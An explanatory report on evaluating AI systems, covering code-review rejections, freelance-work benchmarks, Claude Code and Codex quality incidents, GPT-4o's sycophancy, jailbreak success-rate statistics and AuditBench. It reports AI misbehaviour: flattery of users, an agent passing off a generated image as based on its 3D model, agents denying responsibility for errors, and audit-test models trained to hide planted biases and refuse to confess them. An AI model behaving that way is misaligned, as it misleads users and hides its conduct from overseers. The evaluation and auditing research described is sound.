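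The topics of reviewers' comments don't reliably show why they rejected a change. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) compared comments on 483 rejected pull requests with those on 2,035 accepted ones. Features and functional correctness were the main topic in both groups. Security was the clearest difference, appearing in 5.6% of the rejected pull requests and 3.1% of the accepted ones.

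Some comments do show what automatic tests miss. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes a case in which an agent edited the instructions for using a piece of software. The reviewer pointed out that people more often used a different function, which was already in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for references to existing code outside the change and found them in 6.5%, which is probably an underestimate. These references were more common in larger projects, as you would expect if reviewers supply knowledge that is hard to find. But the pattern was similar for pull requests by people, so it isn't a weakness specific to agents.

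On GitHub, maintainers may reject a change because nobody wanted the feature, somebody else had already built it, or the change was too large for anyone to read. The maintainers in METR's study could not give these reasons, because their projects had already decided to fix every problem in the study. They also knew that they would never have to maintain the code they accepted. But METR got a decision on every change and could compare five models on the same problems, with human work as a baseline. Peralta and colleagues attributed 24% of Devin's rejections on GitHub and 48% of Codex's to clear faults in the agent's work, but this doesn't show that Codex writes worse code, because each agent worked on different tasks in different projects.

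### Judging freelance work beyond code

Automatic tests can check very little of work such as a house plan or an animated advertisement, so evaluators depend on reviewers from the start. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelance professionals had completed, mostly for paying clients. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average. An agent gets the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work.

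Three evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's, and the majority decides. The agent's work counts as a success if it meets the instructions at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects counted as successes.

The researchers first tried detailed checklists for each project. They found that work could satisfy every item but fall short of professional standards, especially in design. A logo might contain the right name, colours and symbol and still look amateurish. The researchers replaced the checklists with an overall judgement and a written justification.

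They then grouped about 400 of these evaluations by the problems they described. Poor quality affected 46% of the agents' work, missing parts 36%, corrupted or unusable files 18%, and inconsistencies 15%. A piece of work could have several problems. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and another drew a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Some of these faults, such as a video's wrong length, would be easy to check automatically, but it is much harder to write a program that can tell whether the animation looks professional.

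Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of the acceptance decisions. As in Scale AI's audit, high agreement means little when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94% of the time. With acceptance rates of about 40%, random decisions would agree only about half the time, so measuring agreement would now be much more informative. Having evaluators judge a second professional's work in place of the agent's would also show how often they reject good work, as METR's study did with human-written changes.

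Agents have improved quickly on this standard. The best automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

Changes to the tests, as well as better models, contributed to the rise. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* states that the original tests allowed each agent to spend $30 per project. For the later tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, and gave the agents more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, until this critic was satisfied or the money ran out. Many of the original rejections were for missing parts and broken files, faults that such a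 critic can catch.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an agent that opened the files and judged the work. It adjusted this judge until its acceptance rate for earlier models was about 3%, matching the human evaluators, then applied it to two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
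| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking progress. It had agreed with people on the older models, but it overestimated the newer models' success more than twofold. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, malformed 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are still weak at using 3D software.

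### When reviewers change their standards

Reviewers often discover what they want only when they see work that lacks it. A maintainer may accept several changes with long explanatory comments, then realise after the tenth that the comments make the code harder to read, and start rejecting changes that have them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this *criteria drift*, having observed it among developers who were grading the outputs of language models. Grading requires criteria, but it also helps people decide what their criteria are.

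Drift in a maintainer's standards can distort a comparison between models. If the maintainer reviews all of one model's changes before starting on another's, the second model will face a stricter standard. In METR's study, the maintainers reviewed changes in several rounds, each of which mixed the models and included any one problem at most once. METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient between rounds, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall in acceptance of up to about 6 points per round. It also can't show whether the reasons for rejection changed while the acceptance rate stayed the same.

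A list of rejection reasons written in advance contains only the reasons people expected. Nakashima and colleagues started with the list from an earlier study of one agent and had to add four reasons when they studied five agents. One new reason was that someone had opened the pull request only to try out an agent.

Ehsani and colleagues built their own list of reasons as they read. After 50 pull requests, the two people sorting them had a kappa of only 0.55. They discussed their disagreements and added a group for problems specific to agents, such as ignoring a reviewer's instructions. After another 50, kappa for all 100 was 0.91. That figure includes the first 50, on which the pair had already settled their disagreements, so agreement on the new 50 alone was probably lower.

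A list of rejection reasons that keeps changing is useful for discovering reasons, but it can't measure how common they are, because fewer categories were available for the early cases. Evaluators can do both by developing the list on a pilot sample, then fixing it and sorting every case again. To check for drift in reviewers' judgments, they can give reviewers some of the early work again at the end, without telling them it's a repeat. The list should still include "other", with space for an explanation. If reviewers choose it often, a reason is missing from the list, and their explanations will usually show what it is.

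## User complaints that no metric registered

The maintainers in METR's study judged every change they saw. Users complain only when something bothers them enough, but there are far more of them, and they use a system in ways that nobody thought to test. For example, an airline customer might ask the agent for a new flight and an aisle seat, then leave for an hour. When the customer returns, the agent has lost the seat request and books a middle seat. If every test conversation runs without a break, the pass rate won't reflect this fault. The airline will learn of it only if customers complain and somebody works out that the break matters.

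### Three changes to Claude Code

Something similar happened in spring 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users complained that it seemed less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive, and some reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

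| Change | In effect | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning after an hour's break | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

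Anthropic made the first change because some users waited so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. Its tests showed that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. The tests did detect the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

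The third change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every session. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

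A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the true pass rate falls from 70% to 67%, an evaluator needs more than 3,700 independent attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Running many evaluations also makes it likely that one will show a small drop by chance. Anthropic doesn't give its sample sizes, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

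The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The first didn't affect users who had manually chosen high effort, and the second didn't affect those who never left a session idle for an hour. Anthropic began investigating in early March, when only the first change was in effect. The other two came during the investigation. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) notes that users waited about seven weeks after the first change for an explanation.

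### Why staff use missed the caching fault

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see on later turns why it made an edit. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of recent conversations, which reduces the computation needed for the next turn. The copy expires when a session is idle for long enough. Since a resumed session would have to be processed again anyway, Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning at that point so that there would be less to process.

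The deletion was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. The repeated deletions also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits early.

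The faulty code passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how messages were queued. The other changed how reasoning was displayed and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

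Anthropic later gave the faulty changes to its automatic code reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic said that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It also said it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt and gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

### A user's audit of 6,852 sessions

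Before Anthropic published its explanation, a user had measured the decline in their own logs. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 Claude Code session files covering January 30 to April 1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis. LeadDev attributes a GitHub analysis with the same totals to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD.

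The audit measured what the agent did, such as how many files it read for each edit it made:

| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures are better evidence than a general impression that the agent has become worse, but the user's work changed too. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March the user ran five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. Some of the change in the measures may therefore reflect different tasks and less supervision. The early baseline is also small, since the published percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 15,000 in each of the other two.

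The audit attributes the complaints to a reduction in the model's reasoning. In early March, Claude Code began leaving the text of the reasoning out of the session files, and complaints grew as it did so. The audit estimated the length of the missing text from a signature attached to each block of reasoning, which had correlated closely with length (0.97) while both were available. It estimated that the typical length had already fallen about two thirds by late February.

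Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that leaving out the text changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned. He pointed to two other changes. Opus 4.6 had set its own reasoning length since February 9, a feature called adaptive thinking, and Anthropic had lowered the default effort in early March.

A few hours later, after reading five conversations that another user had reported, bcherny found a different problem. All five had used high effort, so the new default couldn't be the cause. On the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number, it had produced no reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning that feature off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another still got poor results.

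The audit was better at detecting a change than at explaining it. Several changes happened within a few weeks, so their timing can't show which one mattered. Anthropic could check what the display setting did, while a user could only infer it. But the three causes Anthropic listed don't explain everything in the logs, because the number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the first week of February to 2.8 in the third, before the earliest of the three changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the audit's symptoms closely match those causes, but the logs include only about a week of the caching fault and end before the instruction to write less was added.

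Claude Code had separate settings for effort, adaptive thinking and the display of reasoning, so users could have tested some of these explanations by changing one setting at a time.

### Server faults that benchmarks missed

Anthropic had been through a similar investigation the year before. Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, and by the end of the month the reports were frequent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its models:

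- From August 5, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations.
- From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- New code deployed at about the same time exposed an older fault in a compiler, which sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

The first bug initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a benchmark of 500 questions sent through the same system would have contained about four affected answers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had one bad answer after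 another while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still get the final result right. Anthropic also failed to connect a sudden rise in complaints on August 29 with the change it had made that day.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis because Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers may learn from an angry forum post that something is wrong, but a report sent through the product can also give them the conversation in which it happened.

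Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, though the fix did not reach every platform until September 18, and it withdrew the other two changes between September 2 and 12. It developed evaluations that can better distinguish a working installation of a model from a broken one, and decided to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve the public.

### An investigation that found only small causes

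Complaints can also rise without one large fault causing them. In autumn 2025, more users began saying that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had got worse, though the company's own use and main product metrics showed no decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI assigned a team to spend a week proposing and testing possible causes.

OpenAI first changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware it had run on. The engineers were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. They found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that quality fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more. Another bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tests ruled out several other possible causes, including web search and two months of changes to the prompts.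 Users had also been connecting more tools to Codex, so some may have been giving it harder tasks.

The investigation missed at least one fault. Users had complained that tasks took too long, but OpenAI's monitoring showed that response times had improved overall. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traces some of the slowness to a security measure in a version released on October 1. The measure removed settings that tell programs where to find certain libraries. Programs started by Codex then ran without fast mathematical software or the graphics processor, and gave no error message. In one of Fitch's tests, a calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24.

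The removal happened before Codex's logging began, and it harmed only users with certain computer setups. Fitch reported the cause and a way to reproduce it in January 2026, 99 days after the faulty release, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. An investigation that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a complaint is unfounded, especially if the investigators couldn't recreate the user's setup.

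### When users like the failure

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it too eager to please users, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that evaluations before release generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one, and the new version seemed popular. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and none of them identified sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI weighed the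 testers' vague concerns against the favourable results and released the update.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI's account suggests one reason the user trial didn't help. The trial relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter them more, and a test that measures approval will count this as an improvement.

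OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

### Failures that draw no complaint

Users can't report a mistake they don't notice, and many who do notice leave without complaining. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how many failures go unreported as a result. They used language models to classify 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and counted some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. The user gave a clear sign of a problem in 12% of these, no sign in 79%, and mixed signs in the rest.

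Much of that silence came from the 63% of conversations in which the user sent only one message and so never replied to the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

The number of failures is also uncertain. Two models agreed on 94% of the labels, but both worked from the same summary of signals in each conversation. When they read the conversations instead, they agreed on 86%. Even where the models agreed, the user might not have called the conversation a failure.

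Potts and Sudhof then had newer models answer 2,000 of the original single messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because the original users never saw the new answers and couldn't react to them.

The opposite approach is to ask users directly. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, built a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation, say what they were trying to do, describe how it went, and rate it from 1 to 5. In a two-week trial, 25 students supplied 194 usable conversations. The researchers recorded a failure only when a student's note or rating indicated that the student had not achieved their goal.

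The average rating was 4.19, yet 45 conversations (23%) contained a failure. Those 45 averaged 3.02 and the others 4.54. If the failed conversations had been rated as highly as the others, the overall average would have risen by only 0.35, so a developer who tracked that average could easily overlook a failure rate of nearly a quarter. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave a rating of 4, and nothing in the conversation marked it as a failure, but the student wrote that about 10% of the information was inaccurate.

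In 11 of the 45 failures, the student was dissatisfied, but the researchers couldn't assign a cause from the conversation or the note. Some of these notes contain a reason, such as writing that "still sounded very AI". The researchers' list had no category for style, so a longer list might have explained a few of the cases, though only the student could say that the style was a problem.

Students who sent follow-up messages reported failure more often than those who sent one message (30% against 12%). People also write more when the first answer is bad, so long conversations don't necessarily cause failures. The students chose which conversations to submit, so the 23% failure rate can't be generalized to all their use of ChatGPT. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations from people who consent, which would show how much this selection affects the rate.

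### What a pile of complaints contains

Large collections of complaints show which problems people write about in a particular place. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) examined reports about AI features on the public issue tracker of Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. In a checked sample of 169 reports, 49% concerned bugs and only 2.4% concerned hallucination, meaning false statements by the model. Most of the reported difficulties involved things like logging in, usage limits and billing. People use an issue tracker to report software that doesn't work, so the 2.4% is not an estimate of how often the models hallucinate.

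The share of reports about bugs also depends on how the reports are selected. It was 32% in a looser sample of 300 that the researchers had picked by keyword.

App store reviews come from a broader public. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) used a language model to sort about a million reviews of 171 apps by topic. After uninformative reviews were removed, the model was right for 91% of the reviews that people checked. Content moderation repeatedly conflicted with creative freedom, so a complaint that an app refuses a request may describe a safeguard working as its developer intended.

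A review also seldom contains enough detail to identify a cause. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..."* (2025) sorted 361 reviews of AI coding assistants and found that users often criticised the assistants for failing to retain or fetch relevant context. Such a complaint could come from a caching fault like Claude Code's, a limit of the model, or a project too large for the assistant to read.

Many complaints apply only to the person who makes them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted users' criticism from ordinary conversations with chatbots. A language model judged that 48% of it should apply to everyone asking the same question. The rest included cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't wrong, so a test shouldn't require every pasta recipe to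 be vegan.

### Turning a complaint into a test

A complaint such as "it feels slower" can't be tested until somebody turns it into a claim that could be shown to be false. Fitch claimed that a program started by Codex should receive the same settings as one started by the user. The test takes seconds and compares the relevant settings printed in both cases, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of speed. Anthropic similarly responded to the stray Thai and Chinese characters by adding a check for unexpected characters before it releases new software.

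The test has to reproduce the original conditions. For the airline customer who went to lunch, an evaluator could run the same conversation many times without a break and many times with an hour's pause after the request for an aisle seat, then compare how often the agent books the wrong seat. The test should fail on the faulty software and pass on the repaired software, and if it passes on both, it doesn't reproduce the fault.

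Assessing complaints about quality usually requires a judge that knows what to look for. Don-Yehiya and colleagues damaged good answers in ways they could track. For example, they changed a database command that deletes inactive accounts so that it would delete every account. Models then tried to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's criticism. The researchers took the cases where only the version written with the criticism had repaired the damage, and asked a strong judge model which version was better.

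The judge chose the repaired version in 81% of these cases when a small model had written both, but in only 55% when a stronger model had. Ties counted as errors, so guessing would not be expected to score 50%. In real conversations the figures were 54% and 34%, but these are less reliable because people agreed only weakly with the labels for which versions had solved the problem (kappa 0.24). When a judge was instead told the correction and asked whether an answer made it, its verdicts on the damaged answers agreed well with people's (kappa 0.81). A specific question such as "Does the command delete only inactive accounts?" is therefore a better test than "Which answer is better?"

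Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, derived such questions from written feedback on about 22,000 medical visits, for which an AI system had drafted the doctor's notes:

1. A language model reads the feedback in batches and proposes questions that a good note would answer with "yes", such as whether it gives a reason for each change of medication.
2. The program merges questions that are nearly identical and drops those that don't apply to every visit.
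3. For each remaining question, a model rewrites ten good notes so that they should fail. If the judge fails to notice in more than three of the ten, the program discards the question.
4. The program selects a short list that covers as much of the feedback as possible with little overlap.

Zhou and colleagues compared the final list of 25 questions with ten questions that a model had written without seeing any feedback. Those ten covered 97.8% of the feedback, against 98.8% for the new list, so the complaints added few new subjects. But the new list was better at detecting damaged notes. When the researchers repeated sentences in good notes or shuffled their order, scores fell significantly only on the new list. Its scores were also significantly higher for notes that experts preferred than for ones they rejected, which was not true of the ten questions. Some of this advantage may come from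 having more questions.

Simple counts can also be used to monitor a model continuously. The user behind the Claude Code audit wrote a script that looked for more than 30 phrases Claude used when it stopped early or denied responsibility for an error, such as "should I continue?" and "not caused by my changes", and made Claude keep working whenever it found one. The script triggered 173 times between March 8 and March 25 and never before March 8. benvanik proposes that Anthropic monitor such phrases across all users.

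The earlier zero may only reflect that the script didn't exist yet, because the user added each phrase after seeing Claude use it. A fair comparison of the two periods would require searching the older sessions for the same phrases. A phrase count also doesn't distinguish excuses from accurate reports. In the discussion under Cherny's first reply, one programmer said that Claude had correctly identified errors that were in a project before Claude started work on it, and the script would have counted those statements as violations too.

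## How methods for finding failures are compared

Suppose the airline can't afford every kind of search, so it tries two on its booking agent before choosing. It spends $1,000 on an automated search for messages that make the agent fail, and $1,000 on an expert who reads trajectories. Its engineers first plant ten faults in the agent so that they can count how many each method finds. The numbers here are invented:

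| | Automated search | Expert audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 200 | 40 |
| Real failures among them | 120 (60%) | 36 (90%) |
| Failure modes | 4 | 9 |
| Serious failure modes | 3 | 2 |
| Planted faults found | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The search found more real failures and more serious failure modes, while the audit raised fewer false alarms, found more varied failures and missed fewer of the planted faults. An airline might prefer the search if it wants to prevent the worst accidents, or the audit if it wants a full list of repairs.

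The same measure can rank two methods differently depending on which costs are included. The search cost about $8 per real failure and the audit about $28, but the search's figure excludes the cost of checking the 200 cases it flagged. At $15 each, checking adds $3,000 and raises the search's cost to $33 per real failure. The audit's cost stays at $28 because the expert checked cases while reading.

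Real comparisons produce similar conflicts. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students to look for failures in a shopping assistant, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. The AI suggested messages, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With this help, the average share of messages that caused a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average student tried 3.3 strategies instead of 2.5. But the average number of failure types each student looked for rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

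*Recall*, the share of known faults that a method finds, doesn't show whether the method's other reports are real faults or false alarms. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested how many known faults language models could find in the benchmark BixBench. Gemini 3.0 Flash reported 114 faults and exactly matched 45.8% of the known ones. When it also received summaries of agents' runs, it reported 105 and matched 66.7%. These percentages fit a list of 24 known faults, with 11 matched the first time and 16 the second, so most of the reports had no exact match. The unmatched reports may have included partial matches, real faults missing from the list, and false alarms.

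### Success rates from different numbers of attempts

In red teaming, researchers usually compare methods by *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which a method gets the target system to comply. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are meaningless. Each rate estimates an underlying probability, so comparing two rates makes sense only if the probabilities describe the same kind of success and each rate estimates its probability accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

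A published comparison of two attack methods on one of Meta's Llama 2 models reported success rates of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for the older one. But the new method had 392 attempts at each request, while the older method had one. If each independent attempt at a request has only a 1% chance of working, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will work. The new method may still be better, but these two rates can't establish that. A fair test would give both methods the same number of attempts.

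Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the new method's 100 requests under each of its 49 model settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 for nearly all settings, while the at-least-once rate over 49 attempts varied much more. Some settings raised the chance of success from almost zero to a small value for many requests and lowered it for others. This barely changed the average but greatly changed how many requests worked at least once.

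A larger published study compared 17 attack methods with a baseline of plain harmful requests. Each method had about 50 attempts per request, but the baseline had one. On the smallest Llama 2 model, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best method on 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request to the same model 50 times and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of them. They used a different judge and a setting that made replies more random, so the 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable. But most of the other methods succeeded on fewer than 60% of requests, and a complicated method is of little use if repeating the plain request works as well.

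A success rate can also be misleading if the requests don't clearly break the developer's policy. The same study reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricts. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that only one clearly broke the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers an allowed question hasn't failed, so much of the reported success may not be evidence of a safety problem.

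These mismatches matter when someone uses the rates to rank methods or systems, but not when the aim is only to show that a system can fail. The three audits of τ-bench had a similar problem because each counted different things as violations.

### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

Even if two studies measure the same thing, with the same requests and the same number of attempts, a judge model's mistakes can make one system look less safe than another.

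Let *θ* be the true share of outputs that are failures. The judge correctly flags some of these, and the share it flags is its *true positive rate* (TPR). It also wrongly flags some of the acceptable outputs, and that share is its *false positive rate* (FPR). The failures contribute TPR × *θ* to the observed rate. The acceptable outputs make up 1 − *θ* of the total and contribute FPR × (1 − *θ*). Therefore

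observed rate = TPR × *θ* + FPR × (1 − *θ*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs:

| | TPR | FPR | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

System B looks 14 points worse, although the systems are equally unsafe. Testing more outputs would only make the false difference look more certain. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it is 80% in both cases.

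Judges make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Judge errors can also hide a real difference between methods, especially when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs. If 1% of outputs are failures, the judge flags 5.9% of outputs, and about 85% of those are false alarms. If a better search doubles the true failure rate to 2%, the share flagged rises only to 6.7%.

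An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by solving the equation for *θ*:

*θ* = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for system B, as it should. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent formula, with the two error rates estimated from outputs that people have labelled. It also provides a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in those estimates.

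*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction works poorly when the judge is weak. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.45, the formula divides by 0.10, so a 2-point error in the observed rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate. Reusing the error rates measured on one system for another saves labelling, but it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both. Correcting system B with system A's error rates would give 73% instead of 50%.

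*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how much judges' errors vary in red teaming. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models and had people label 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers then gave four other judges a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average these judges did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the replies. For plain requests, one judge correctly labeled 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

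The "coin flip" in the title describes how judges perform only on replies that one judge had already flagged as unsafe, rightly or wrongly. The sample therefore left out the many plain refusals that judges easily recognise as safe. But flagged replies determine the success rate, so errors on them matter a lot.

In one of the study's comparisons, correcting for false alarms moved the method with the highest reported success rate to last place. That method can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, and each attempt gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless reply. The correction multiplies each success rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed. Nobody labelled the harmful replies that the first judge missed, so the correction can't account for them, and the corrected ranking is also uncertain.

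Using several judges isn't a reliable solution, because for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting a success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

### AuditBench

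Checking flagged outputs shows how many are real failures, but not how many failures a method missed. To measure that, researchers train faults into models and see which methods find them. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

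To plant each of the 14 behaviours, the researchers trained some models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that had it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them not to confess. One method taught the model to imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised confessions. Using every combination of behaviour, planting method and confession training produced 56 models.

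An *investigator agent*, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, then tried to work out what was wrong with each model. In all 13 configurations, it could set the model's instructions and chat with it over several turns, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to list ten guesses, and a judge model checked whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

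| What the investigator could use | Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | none | 35.5% |
| Other ways of getting text from the model | 3 | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with another model writing and sending many varied inputs | 3 | 51.6–58.0% |
| Results from an existing automated auditing program | 1 | 30.9% |
| Tools that read or change the model's internal values | 5 | 22.3% for the worst |

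The three best tools all used a second model to produce varied inputs. Without that second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Differences of a point or two mean little here, because each configuration's 896 runs covered only 14 behaviours, and repeated runs on the same model tend to give similar results.

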